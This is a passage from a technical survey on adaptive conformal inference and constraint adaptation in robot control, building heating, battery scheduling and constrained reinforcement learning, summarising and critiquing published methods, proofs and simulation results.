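The result of the forecast for time t changes the level for time t + τ and leaves those in between alone. With τ = 5, the level at step 6 depends on the level and the outcome at step 1, and on nothing that happened at steps 2 to 5. The rule therefore splits into five separate sequences, each of which is ordinary adaptive conformal inference running at a fifth of the speed:

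| Sequence | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | step 6 | step 11 | step 16 |
| 2 | step 2 | step 7 | step 12 | step 17 |
| 3 | step 3 | step 8 | step 13 | step 18 |
| 4 | step 4 | step 9 | step 14 | step 19 |
| 5 | step 5 | step 10 | step 15 | step 20 |

The earlier proof applies to each sequence, and adding up the results gives a bound for the whole run. If all the sequences start at the same level α₁, it is

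|M/T − α| ≤ τ × (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

where M is again the number of misses. This is τ times the bound without delay. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the number of misses could differ from its target by up to 181 without delay, and by up to 905 with a delay of five steps. The limit on extra misses rises from 21 to 105. The worst losing streak grows in the same way, from 23 misses to 115, because each sequence has to push its own level below zero before it outputs the full set.

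A delay of τ steps also changes the bound on momentary risk. D becomes the average movement of the ideal level over τ steps instead of one, and the best step size is still √(2D). If the ideal level drifts steadily in one direction, a delay of five steps makes D five times as large and the best step size about 2.2 times as large.

### Delay relative to memory

El Halabi and Brandt argue that a delay should be judged by whether old errors still help predict new ones, rather than by its number of steps. They define the delay-to-memory ratio r = τ/L, where τ is the delay in steps and L is the number of steps over which the relevant correlation falls to about 37% of its initial value. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.95, L is 19.5 steps, a delay of five steps gives r = 0.26, and errors five steps apart still have a correlation of 0.77. If the correlation between successive errors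 is 0.6, L is about 2 steps, the same delay gives r = 2.6, and errors five steps apart have a correlation of only 0.08.

They simulated several kinds of forecast error with delays from 1 to 40 steps and a target miss rate of 10%. Their main measure was the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty for each miss that grows with its distance from the interval. Lower scores are better. If r is the right measure of delay, processes with different memories should get similar scores at the same r. To test this, they grouped the results first by τ and then by r, and calculated how much grouping by r instead of τ reduced the scatter within groups.

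| What persists over time | Reduction in scatter |
|---|---|
| The error itself (AR(1)) | 79% |
| The typical size of the errors (GARCH) | 46% |
| A hidden state that sets the size of the errors | 27% |
| A hidden state that sets both their average and their size | 10% |
| A hidden state that sets their average | 9% |

The ratio works best when errors persist. When the delay was shorter than the memory, the rule could use the correlation between errors, large steps worked best, and scores were generally better than for independent errors. Near r = 1 this advantage disappeared, and the best step dropped sharply, often to the smallest value tested. The bound implies the opposite, that steps should grow with the delay. It ignores the width of the intervals, which the interval score counts, and reacting to stale errors widens the intervals without making them more reliable. With independent errors,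 delay made no difference, and large steps only worsened the score, raising it by about 7% at γ = 0.128.

When only the size of the errors persisted, there was no clear turning point at r = 1. The ratio was more useful for deciding whether to scale the intervals by the current volatility, as Gibbs and Candès did for stocks. Scaling generally helped when the delay was shorter than the memory of the volatility and hurt when it was longer, because the volatility had changed by the time the outcome arrived. When hidden states changed the size of the errors, grouping by r reduced the scatter in the benefit of scaling by more than 80%, though r explained little of the overall score.

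Sudden jumps have no memory length, so El Halabi and Brandt measured how long coverage took to recover. Longer delays generally led to deeper drops in coverage, but not always to slower recovery. After a jump of four standard deviations in the average error, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. They suggest that the larger steps they used for the longest delays compensated for the delay. They picked those steps by comparing scores over the simulated runs, which a designer can't do in advance. The designer would also have to estimate L from data, whereas it was known exactly in the simulations.

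### A margin for the whole planning horizon

Some controllers need a margin that holds for a whole stretch of future time. A drone that plans half a second ahead needs a margin that covers how far the wind might push it during that half second, and the controller can check whether the margin was large enough only afterwards. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) handles this with the same interleaving. If the half second contains ten time steps, the controller keeps ten thresholds and uses them in turn. When a window ends, the controller updates the threshold used for that window and uses the new value for the next one.

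The drone in their simulation also learns during flight by updating a neural network that predicts the aerodynamic forces. The margin has to cover the network's remaining error. The drone can't measure this error directly because it measures its position and speed but not its acceleration. The score is therefore the largest difference between the actual and predicted change in the drone's state over any part of the last half second.

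This gap measures the accumulated effect of the disturbance, while the controller needs a limit on its strength at each instant. The conversion from one to the other assumes that the disturbance can't change faster than some known rate R. A disturbance that reaches strength d must then build up and die away gradually, so if the horizon is long enough, its accumulated effect is at least d²/(2R). A threshold of q on the accumulated effect therefore limits the strength to √(2Rq). For larger thresholds, a second formula accounts for the short horizon.

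In the long run, the drone is guaranteed to stay safe throughout at least a fraction 1 − α of its planning windows, provided that the assumed rate R is correct and the controller always has a safe action available for the current margin. The second condition is hard to meet because a larger margin leaves fewer safe actions.

In the simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly through a narrow gap between obstacles in changing wind. The margin covered the true disturbance 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the drone got through. A comparison method that estimated the disturbance differently covered it only 50% of the time, and the drone hit an obstacle. With the network's learning switched off, the disturbance was larger and the margin grew to match. The larger margin still covered the disturbance 94% of the time, but the drone could not fit through the gap. These are single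 flights of about 100 control steps, so each of the ten thresholds had at most about ten updates, far too few for a long-run guarantee to explain the result.

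## Can decisions be calibrated without prediction sets?

A margin that covers the forecast errors may leave a machine with no way forward, as it did for the drone that could not fit through the gap. But many forecast errors don't change what the machine should do. A robot crossing a square doesn't need an accurate forecast for someone walking away from it on the far side. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore drop the prediction set and apply the feedback to the decision itself. Their method, Conformal Decision Theory, needs a family of decisions ordered from cautious to bold, and a parameter λ that selects one. On an assembly line, for example, λ could be the speed of the conveyor belt.

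After each decision, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and moves the dial:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − lossₜ)

The target ε is the average loss the designer accepts, and it replaces the target rate α. The next decision is more cautious after a loss above ε and less cautious after a loss below it. If the dial is the working level and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this method is adaptive conformal inference. But the loss can take values in between, such as the share of items a robot drops, and the dial can control anything that makes the system more or less careful.

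### Eventual safety

Decisions have no equivalent of the full prediction set, so Lekeufack and colleagues have to assume a safe fallback. They call a family of decisions eventually safe if there is a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever the dial stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε_safe, whatever happens in the world. The guarantee requires ε_safe to be no higher than the target ε. The K steps allow for inertia, since even the most cautious planner may need several steps to change a robot's course.

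Adding up the updates, as in the proof for the basic rule, gives

average loss after t steps = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt)

The average can therefore stay above the target only if the dial keeps falling. Eventual safety stops the fall, because the dial can never go below λ_safe − Kη. Suppose it did, and take the first step at which this happened. One update moves the dial by at most η, so the dial must have been below λ_safe at each of the previous K steps. The average loss over those steps was then at most ε, which means that the dial did not fall over that stretch. It must already have been below λ_safe − Kη at the start of the stretch, which contradicts the choice of the first such step. Inserting the lowest possible value of the dial gives the bound:

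average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

If the dial starts 1 unit above λ_safe, the step size is 0.1 and K is 5, the second term is 15/t. After 1,000 steps, the average loss is at most 1.5 percentage points above the target. The method doesn't guarantee a matching lower limit on the average loss, so it doesn't need a setting that is certain to fail, such as the empty prediction set.

If no safe setting exists, the dial keeps falling without bringing the average loss down to the target. For example, if the average loss is 10 percentage points above the target at every setting, the dial drops by an average of 0.1η per step. It is then slow to recover if conditions become harmless. After 1,000 such steps the dial is 100η lower, and a rule with a target of 5% needs 2,000 steps without any loss to bring it back to where it started.

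A designer can cap the value being adjusted, but this weakens the guarantee. In *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, Hu (2026) adjusts how much acceleration a simulated drone allows for in the motion of obstacles, up to a fixed maximum. The bound on the miss rate then has an extra term, U/T, where U is the number of updates, out of T, that would have pushed the value past the maximum. The theory does not limit U, but an operator can count it during the run to see how much the bound has weakened.

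Whether a safe setting exists also depends on what others do. If people and vehicles avoid a stopped drone, Hu's drone can brake to a safe stop in about 1.3 seconds almost anywhere clear of walls. If traffic doesn't yield, a drone stopped in a lane is in danger, so it needs a refuge outside the lanes that it can reach in time. The K steps in the definition of eventual safety would then have to give the drone enough time to get there.

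### The pedestrian experiment

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their controller on a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead recordings of people moving around the Stanford campus. They added a virtual robot that had to cross a crowded area from a fixed start to a fixed goal. At each step, the robot's planner balanced progress towards the goal against distance from the predicted positions of pedestrians. The dial λ was the weight on distance, so here a larger value meant more caution. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

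The aggressive planner gave distance no weight, and the conservative one gave it a large fixed weight. The set-based planner used adaptive conformal inference with a 1% target miss rate to draw regions around the predicted positions, and avoided those regions. The direct controller used feedback to adjust the weight.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
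|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | – | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.06 m |
| Set-based | 0 | 27.2 s | yes | 0.08 m | 5.20 m |
| Set-based | 0.01 | 26.7 s | yes | 0.80 m | 4.58 m |
| Set-based | 0.1 | 24.7 s | yes | 0.79 m | 4.77 m |
| Direct | 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.30 m |
| Direct | 100 | 17.4 s | no | 1.14 m | 3.79 m |
| Direct | 500 | 17.3 s | no | 1.12 m | 3.99 m |
| Direct | 1,000 | 16.2 s | no | 1.27 m | 3.60 m |
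| Conservative | – | never | no | 2.27 m | 6.29 m |

The direct controller was faster than the set-based planner at every step size, and it avoided collisions at step sizes of 100 and above. At a step size of 50 it collided, even though its average distance was 3.3 metres, well above the target. The average can be satisfactory despite brief, dangerous approaches, and in that run the robot spent 5% of its time within 87 centimetres of someone.

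A large average distance from people does not rule out collisions. The aggressive planner ignored people altogether and collided, yet its average distance was larger than that of any direct controller. All the planners beat the 2-metre target, so the guarantee can't explain why some collided and others did not. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the planners responded, because with a small step size the weight on distance rose too slowly when someone came near. All the results come from one scene with the same start and goal, so they are weak evidence that a step size of 100 would be large enough elsewhere.

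*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) uses the same dataset with a different kind of controller, which restricts the robot's motion towards each pedestrian. The dial tightens or loosens this restriction. The loss measures how much looser the restriction was than it would have been with perfect forecasts, and it can be negative. In the same scene that Lekeufack and colleagues used, four versions with a target of −0.1 all had average losses close to the target, between −0.083 and −0.099, but the number of video frames with a collision ranged from 0 to 23.

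In another scene, a version with perfect forecasts and no feedback still had 12 collision frames because the robot could not follow its planned speeds exactly. Targets of −0.2 and −0.4, which made the restriction stricter than perfect forecasts would require, reduced that number to zero. Huriot and Sibai state that their method guarantees a bound on the average loss, but not collision avoidance.

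### How larger prediction sets can cause harm

Lekeufack and colleagues give two reasons for the set-based planner's collisions. Sometimes the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that no path remained, and the robot stood still while pedestrians walked into it. The pedestrians' movements were recorded in advance, so they could not step aside, and the experiment probably overstates the second danger for robots among attentive people.

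A single forecast error can stop the robot. From a working level of 0.01, one miss with a step size of 0.1 lowers the level to −0.089. Each success raises it by only 0.001, so the sets stay infinite for about 90 steps. In one case, wrong forecasts for a pedestrian blocked the robot even though the pedestrian was far away and not in its path. An infinite set can't miss, so the rule counts every step as a success while the robot stands still, even if someone walks into it.

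*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the freezing robot problem, in which overcautious forecasts for many individual people can together block every path. Citing earlier work, it adds that even perfect forecasts would not solve the problem, because a planner that doesn't expect people to make room for the robot will still choose highly evasive routes. Smaller prediction sets would therefore only partly solve the problem.

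Excessive caution can also slow a robot without stopping it. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection. It cites one study in which a robot performed three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while in another study robots stopped completely only at 0.55.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) encountered the problem in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, which simulates a drone dodging a frisbee. With a target failure rate of 5%, the planner found a workable path 81% of the time with their adaptive sets, compared with 90% and 98% for two other ways of estimating uncertainty. They attribute the shortfall to sudden jumps in the size of the sets when the step size is too large. When the planner found a path, the drone always avoided the frisbee, though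 it passed closer to it than with the other methods. The paper's long-run guarantee assumes that the planner always finds a path, so it does not cover the 19% of the time when it found none.

Planning for the worst case has a similar drawback. In one of Hu's simulated crowds, a drone had 39 collisions without a filter and none with a filter that assumed the worst about every obstacle, but the filter also cut the share of completed flights from 95.5% to 83.1%.

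### When the average is the right target

A limit on average loss is more useful when a single failure does little harm. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt. The controller adjusts the belt's speed, aiming for 5% failed grasps. The robot attempts more grasps at higher speeds but also fails more often. In their model, the failure rate is 20% at full speed and 5% at a quarter of full speed, but the controller isn't given these rates.

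Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the controller did as well as a rule given the right speed in advance, and its average failure rate stayed within the 5% limit. Two standard learning algorithms, one designed to maximize successful grasps and the other to minimize failures, both exceeded it. Here the factory wants to control the average failure rate itself, and slowing the belt reliably reduces it.

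One drawback is that the controller takes more risk whenever losses are below the target, whether or not the extra risk is profitable. In one simulation, the designers allowed a stock trader to lose 25% a year on its losing trades. When its forecasts were slightly worse than useless, it still lost the full 25% on those trades, while a more cautious trader based on adaptive conformal inference lost much less.

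### Weighting violations by severity

Conformal Decision Theory accepts a loss that depends on severity, but it controls only one average, which can't distinguish many small harms from a few large ones. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, limit both the frequency of violations and their average cost. Their controller gives every state a safety score, which is negative when the system has broken its limit. It predicts the score that each possible action would lead to and accepts only actions with a predicted score at least as large as the current margin. The margin is a quantile of past forecast errors, chosen by a working level. After each step, the rule computes

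loss = e(1 + βc)

Here e is 1 if the forecast error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The cost c measures the severity of a violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is 0 if the system stayed within its limit. The designer chooses β, which determines how much severity counts. The working level then changes by γ(α − loss). With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and β = 100, values that Wu and colleagues used in several experiments, the three possible cases are:

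| Outcome | Loss | Change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Error within the margin | 0 | +0.001 |
| Error beyond the margin, but no violation | 1 | −0.009 |
| Error beyond the margin and a violation of cost 0.05 | 6 | −0.059 |

The standard rule lowers the level by 0.009 in both of the last two cases. The cost-aware rule takes 59 clean outcomes to undo the violation, compared with nine for a harmless miss.

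Both guarantees hold because the average loss converges to α. Every accepted action has a predicted score at least as large as the margin, so a violation can occur only if the forecast error exceeds the margin. Each violation therefore adds at least 1 to the total loss, so the long-run share of violations is at most α. A violation of cost c also adds at least βc to the total, so the long-run average cost is at most α/β. A designer can first choose α to limit the frequency, then choose β to limit the cost. With the values above, the limits are 10% and 0.001.

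Since no violation costs more than 1, the standard rule could also keep the average cost below 0.001, but it would need a target miss rate of 0.1%. That target would restrict harmless misses as tightly as severe violations. The cost-aware rule allows more misses as long as they do little damage.

Both guarantees assume that some action always passes the check, even at the maximum margin. Wu and colleagues suggest a reliable recovery action, such as emergency braking or hovering, so the method again needs a safe setting. The need is greater here because a single severe violation can keep the margin at its maximum for a long time. With the same values, a violation of cost 1 lowers the working level from 0.1 to about −0.91, and the controller then keeps the maximum margin for about 900 steps without a violation.

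They tested the rule on four simulated systems, including a pendulum and a car on a hill, for 10,000 steps each. They deliberately chose tasks that rewarded the controller for approaching or breaking the limit. The cost-aware rule had fewer violations and lower average costs than the standard rule on all four. The results for the car include several target rates:

| Target rate | Rule | Violations | Average cost | Task cost (lower is better) |
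|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Standard | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −0.00206 |
| 10% | Cost-aware | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −0.00191 |
| 1% | Standard | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −0.00194 |
| 1% | Cost-aware | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −0.00188 |

At the same target rate, the cost-aware rule looks much safer than the standard rule, but it is also stricter, because severe violations use up the loss allowance and so fewer misses are allowed. The standard rule with a target of 1% had fewer violations, a lower average cost and slightly better task performance than the cost-aware rule with a target of 10%. These figures come from one random seed, and the differences in task performance are small. Still, the results suggest that much of the improvement on this system came from greater caution overall, which a designer could also get by lowering the standard rule's target.

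The cost-aware rule also recovers faster after a severe violation, which is a more distinctive benefit. In a selected stretch of another simulation, where the system's behaviour changed over time, the cost-aware rule recovered after one violation, while the standard rule had ten.

### Switching to a backup policy

A system can also use feedback to decide when to hand over control. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) studies a vehicle with two policies, one that pursues the task and a backup that tries to avoid failure. A neural network estimates from camera images how safe the vehicle will be if it takes a given action and then follows the backup. An ordinary safety filter switches to the backup when this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. But the network is likely to be wrong in situations that were rare in its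 training data, so a threshold that works in familiar conditions may be too low elsewhere.

Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi) adds an adjustable margin to the threshold. After each action, the filter uses the next image to recompute the safety value and compares it with the prediction. The error is the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic, or zero if it was too pessimistic. The margin is a quantile of these errors, and the basic rule adjusts the working level that selects the quantile. After enough overly optimistic predictions, the margin becomes infinite and the backup takes over, while a long run of accurate predictions can reduce the margin to zero.

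In the long run, the task policy acts and the next safety value falls below the required minimum on at most a share α of all steps. The limit is looser when only the steps that the task policy controls are counted. If the policy controls half of all steps and α is 20%, up to 40% of its actions could lead to a value below the minimum.

Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee because it concerns the learned safety value rather than actual collisions. Their method also doesn't certify that the backup is safe. When the margin is infinite, the filter can't record a miss, so the bound would hold even if the backup drove into an obstacle. Conformal Decision Theory has to assume that some setting keeps the real loss low. ACoFi doesn't need this assumption because it counts only errors in the predicted safety value.

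The first test of ACoFi used a simulated car that steered past two obstacles to a goal, with α = 20%. A run took about 600 steps. Under the conditions used in training, the safety value fell below the minimum on an average of 1.2 steps per run with a fixed threshold and never with ACoFi. When random disturbances affected the steering, the average was 4.8 steps with the fixed threshold and 1.7 with ACoFi. When they affected both speed and steering, it was 3.4 with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. The car reached all its goals in every run, and ACoFi used the backup more often than the fixed filter.

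The second test was harder. A car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only images. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Policy | Steps with an unsafe value | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 50% | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, α = 20% | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
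| ACoFi, α = 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi greatly reduced the number of unsafe steps without using the backup much more than the fixed filter did, so it seems to have switched at better moments. However, the car reached only about one goal with either filter, compared with about six without one. The count of unsafe steps also comes from the same learned safety value that controls the switching. If the network rates a dangerous state as safe, the filter may not switch, and the resulting step may not count as unsafe.

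## How do control and reinforcement learning adapt constraints to counted violations?

An office can drop slightly below 21°C for an hour without harming anyone, and preventing every such drop wastes energy. Building heating therefore suits a controller that has a limited allowance of violations and uses it to save energy. The usual tool is model predictive control, which here uses a model of the building and a weather forecast to find the cheapest heating plan for the next few hours, and revises it every hour. To allow for forecast errors, the controller might plan for 21.5°C instead of 21°C, a constraint tightening of half a degree.

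### Why controllers violate less often than they may

Suppose the designer accepts a room temperature below 21°C in up to 10% of hours. A controller that treats this as a chance constraint often has far fewer violations, so it spends more on heating than it needs to. This happens partly because it estimates disturbances cautiously, and partly because violations are practically impossible in some hours. If the sun keeps the room at 24°C all afternoon, the overall violation rate falls, but an ordinary controller doesn't respond by allowing more violations in the evening.

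A subtler cause is that the controller often enforces the limit in every situation that might arise, rather than on average. Lee, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2022) give a small example in *Stochastic MPC with Realization-Adaptive Constraint Tightening*. A system starts at position 3. At each of two steps, the controller can move it by up to 1 in either direction, and then a random disturbance adds −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The final position must be at most 1 with probability at least 2/3.

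Suppose a system starts at 3 and must have at least a 2/3 chance of finishing at 1 or below after two steps. If the controller moves it down by 1 each time, the final position is 1 plus the two disturbances. That is at most 1 in six of the nine possible cases, so the plan meets the requirement. But a common type of controller requires a 2/3 chance again after the first step, regardless of the first disturbance. If that disturbance is +1, the system is still at 3 and has only a 1/3 chance of finishing at 1 or below, so this controller rules out 3 as a starting position. Lee and colleagues adjust how much they tighten the constraint based on the disturbances that have already occurred, which lowered average costs by up to 6% in their examples. Their method uses measured disturbances rather than a count of violations.

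### Adjusting the tightening to the violation rate

The controller in *Adaptively Constrained Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Closed-Loop Constraint Satisfaction* (Oldewurtel, Sturzenegger and colleagues, 2013) does count violations. It starts with a cautious margin based on random samples of future disturbances, tightening the constraint for each hour of the plan by the largest temperature drop that any sample would cause. With five planned heating decisions, a 10% target and 99% confidence, the formula requires 164 samples. A new disturbance has only a 1 in 165 (0.6%) chance of exceeding the largest of 164 samples, so the controller starts out much more cautious than the target requires.

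After each step, the controller computes Yₜ, the share of all steps so far that were violations, and rescales the tightening h:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ × (1 − (α − Yₜ)/γ)

The tightening shrinks when violations have been rarer than the target α and grows when they have been more common. Here γ is a divisor, so a larger value slows these changes, the opposite of its effect as a step size. γ must be larger than α to keep the tightening above zero.

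With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, the values used in the simulation, the tightening shrinks by about 14% in every hour without violations. After a clean first day, only 2.5% of it would remain. If the first violation came at hour 50, Yₜ, the average since the start, would be 2%, still far below the target, and the tightening would shrink by another 11%. The basic rule always increases the margin after a violation, but this rule uses the average since the start, so it can loosen the constraint after a violation if earlier ones were rare.

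### What the convergence argument proves

Oldewurtel and colleagues want the violation rate Yₜ to converge to α. They argue that when the rate is below α, a violation at the next step would reduce the gap |α − Yₜ|, and when it is above α, a step without a violation would. They assume that the controller can set the probability of a violation at the next step anywhere from 0 to 1, so it can always choose the outcome that reduces the gap.

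The exception is when the rate is within 1/(2(t + 1)) of the target. If the target is 10%, for example, the gap is zero after 10 violations in 100 steps, and any outcome at step 101 widens it. Until the rate first enters this band, the gap is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never larger than its current one. The same argument applies again after the rate leaves the band. The band and the jumps inside it get smaller over time, which suggests that the gap shrinks to zero. Oldewurtel and colleagues say they don't prove this last step rigorously.

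The assumption is demanding because the heating must be strong enough to cancel the previous disturbance and still bring the room to any desired temperature within one step. The system also needs at least as many controls as state variables. The paper's example has one heater and three temperatures (the room, the inner wall and the outer wall), so it doesn't meet this second condition. The paper suggests that a weaker condition could replace it, but the theory it presents doesn't cover the simulation.

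Ghosh, Cortes-Aguirre and colleagues (2024) complete the proof for a similar rule in *Adaptive Relaxation based Non-Conservative Chance Constrained Stochastic MPC for Battery Scheduling*. They also assume that the controller can cause or prevent a violation at will, which they call unrealistic. Such a controller could hit any target just by keeping count of violations, so the theorem provides little evidence about whether gradually changing the margin would also hit the target.

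A second theorem, which doesn't need the assumption, states that the expected next value of Yₜ gets ever closer to its current value. But this is true of any running average of violations, because the outcome at step t + 1 can move the average by at most 1/(t + 1). The theorem doesn't show that the rate approaches the target, or even that it settles at any value. For example, the rate would keep rising and falling forever if violations and clean steps alternated in ever longer runs.

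### The heating simulation

The simulated room had to stay at or above 21°C over 30 days of hourly steps, with a target violation rate of 10%. The violation rate overshot the target at first, then came close to it within a couple of days. It overshot because a few hours without a violation remove most of the tightening of the constraint, and without any tightening, a room held exactly at its limit has about a 50% chance of falling below it.

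The convergence argument suggests replacing α − Yₜ in the update with α − Yₜ + (2α − 1)/(2t). For a 10% target, the added term is −0.4/t, so the tightening can't start to shrink until the fifth hour. This correction reduced the overshoot and fades as t grows.

Oldewurtel and colleagues then lowered the limit to 12°C at night, as many buildings do. The overshoot grew again, to more than 50% above the target, and took five to six days to disappear. During the night, the room was far too warm to violate the limit, so the rule counted each of those hours as a success and relaxed the margin for the morning. They fixed this by updating the margin only when the plan reached the tightened limit, so that the outcome carried information about the margin. This made the overshoot much smaller.

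All the simulations used the same random disturbances, so they amount to one test of each version. The results also cover only the violation rate, not how much heating energy the adaptation saved.

### A budget of violations

Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2012) dispense with the gradual adjustment in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, and let the count of past violations set the next constraint directly. After t steps, the designer's allowance is αt violations, of which the system has used vₜ. The controller may then accept a chance of violation at the next step of

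βₜ = α + (αt − vₜ)

but never less than α or more than 1. With α = 20%, the allowance after 22 steps is 4.4 violations. If 5 have occurred, the controller has to keep the next chance of a violation to 20%. If 4 have occurred, it may accept 60%, and if only 3 have, it may ignore the limit for one step.

The controller must also keep the system in a region from which it can always meet the ordinary 20% constraint at the next step. When the unused allowance is large, the system may move further out, as long as it can return before the allowance runs out. Korda and colleagues prove that while the violation rate is at or below α, its expected value after the next step is also at or below α, and that if the rate rises above α, it returns towards α with probability 1. A stricter version never lets the rate exceed α. These guarantees are stronger than a guarantee on the long-run average, but the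 controller needs to know the limits and likely range of the disturbances in advance.

They compared several controllers in one simulated run of 1,000 steps with an allowance of 20%. Costs are relative to a controller that ignores the limits:

| Controller | Relative cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the limits | 1 | 49.4% |
| Violation budget, in expectation | 2.45 | 19.9% |
| Chance constraint at every step | 3.64 | 2.7% |
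| Violation budget, never exceeded | 5.64 | 19.2% |
| No violations | 13.77 | 0% |

The ordinary chance-constrained controller used less than a seventh of its allowance and cost about 50% more than the controller with a budget in expectation. However, using the allowance does not by itself keep the cost low. The strict version had almost as many violations as the one with a budget in expectation but cost more than twice as much, because after using up its allowance it had to stay well inside the limits to rule out another violation.

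A budget of allowed violations makes sense for room temperature, where a violation causes only slight discomfort. It would be a strange rule for a robot near people, because a robot with few past violations would be allowed to move closer to them than the safety distance.

### Estimating the margin by regression

*Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* argues that updating the margin from the average number of violations can converge slowly, and that the method it cites for doing so needs a degree of control that real systems often don't allow. In its alternative, the controller keeps one margin fixed, waits for the system to settle, and records how often violations occur. A regression model then estimates the probability of staying within the limit for every possible margin, including untested ones, and the controller tries the smallest one that seems adequate.

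Given enough data, the chosen margin meets the target to within any small error, with high probability. The theory doesn't require a linear system or a known distribution of disturbances, but the system has to settle into a stable pattern under each margin. In a simulated voltage converter with a 10% target, the violation rate was within one percentage point of the target after about 100 rounds. Costs were lower than with most of the other methods tested, although one did about as well when the disturbances were normally distributed.

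The complaint about slow convergence applies even more to this method. Each round in the simulation took 5,500 steps, so 100 rounds took 550,000. That may be acceptable for a converter that switches many times a second, but at one step per hour, 100 rounds would take 63 years. The method also occasionally tries random margins, some of which cause many violations. The paper suggests allowing only cautious margins at first, then gradually allowing less cautious ones.

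### A year of battery scheduling

Ghosh and colleagues tested their version on a simulation of the Port of San Diego's microgrid, a local electricity network with solar panels and a large battery. Much of the port's electricity bill depends on its highest demand from the grid each month, so discharging the battery at the right time saves money. The operator prefers to keep the battery between 20% and 80% full to protect it, and counts any charge level outside that range as a violation. The target violation rate was 10%.

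Most schemes tighten the limits, so the plan itself never crosses them and violations come only from forecast errors. Ghosh and colleagues relax the limits instead, which lets the controller plan to cross them. The relaxation grows when violations have been rarer than the target and shrinks when they have been more common. They simulated all of 2019 in steps of 15 minutes:

| Limits on the battery's charge | Yearly cost | Violations | Battery cycles |
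|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20–80% | $91,217 | 0% | 165.8 |
| Adaptive | $89,711 | 8.8% | 176.1 |
| Adaptive, restarted at mid-year | $88,837 | 10.6% | 181.5 |
| Fixed at 10–90% | $83,683 | 20.4% | 208.9 |

The adaptive limits saved 1.7%, or 2.6% with the restart. These small savings leave out the cost of wear on the battery, which went through 10 to 16 more cycles. The wider fixed limits saved 8.3%, and more per violation than the adaptive limits, but had twice as many violations as the target. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test a fixed range that would have produced about 10% violations, so the experiment doesn't show that adaptation is better than a well-chosen fixed range. Adaptation does remove the need to find that range beforehand.

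The violation rate overshot the target at first and swung widely until early February. By mid-March the relaxation had almost stopped changing, because each new outcome barely changes an average over thousands of steps. The restart in July erased the record so that the rule would respond to new outcomes again. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a later scheme by Korda's group that gives old violations less and less weight, which makes restarts unnecessary.

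### A penalty weight in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. To make the policy safe as well, the designer can add a second signal, the cost, which might count collisions, and require the expected cost per episode, J, to stay at or below a limit d. A common method turns this requirement into a penalty and trains the policy to maximize

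reward − λ(J − d)

The penalty weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, sets how much reward the policy should give up to avoid one unit of cost. Nobody knows the right weight in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training:

λₜ₊₁ = max{0, λₜ + η(Jₜ − d)}

This is the basic margin rule with the violation replaced by the cost and the target rate by the limit. If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 35 and η is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned price of violation, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and can fall once the policy is safe.

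Adding up the updates gives a familiar kind of bound. Over T rounds,

average cost ≤ d + (λ_final − λ₁)/(ηT)

so the average can stay above the limit only if the weight keeps growing. But nothing in the rule stops it from growing. Unlike the full prediction set, a high penalty weight doesn't rule out violations. It only changes what the policy learns next, and the policy may learn slowly or have no safe behaviour to find.

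*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive limit permits some violations and sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk, which is hard to justify when a violation means a car accident. The violation level that learning needs to progress also varies widely, from about 17 in the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 in others. The paper therefore recommends a limit of zero. However, because costs are never negative, the update above can never lower the weight when the limit is zero, so one accident early in training would raise the penalty permanently.

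### Why the penalty weight lags and oscillates

The weight is a running total of past excess costs, so it responds late. If a policy starts over the limit, the weight rises until the cost comes down to the limit. By then the weight is higher than it needs to be, so the policy keeps getting more cautious and the cost drops below the limit. The weight then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit. At that point the weight is too low, and the cost overshoots again.

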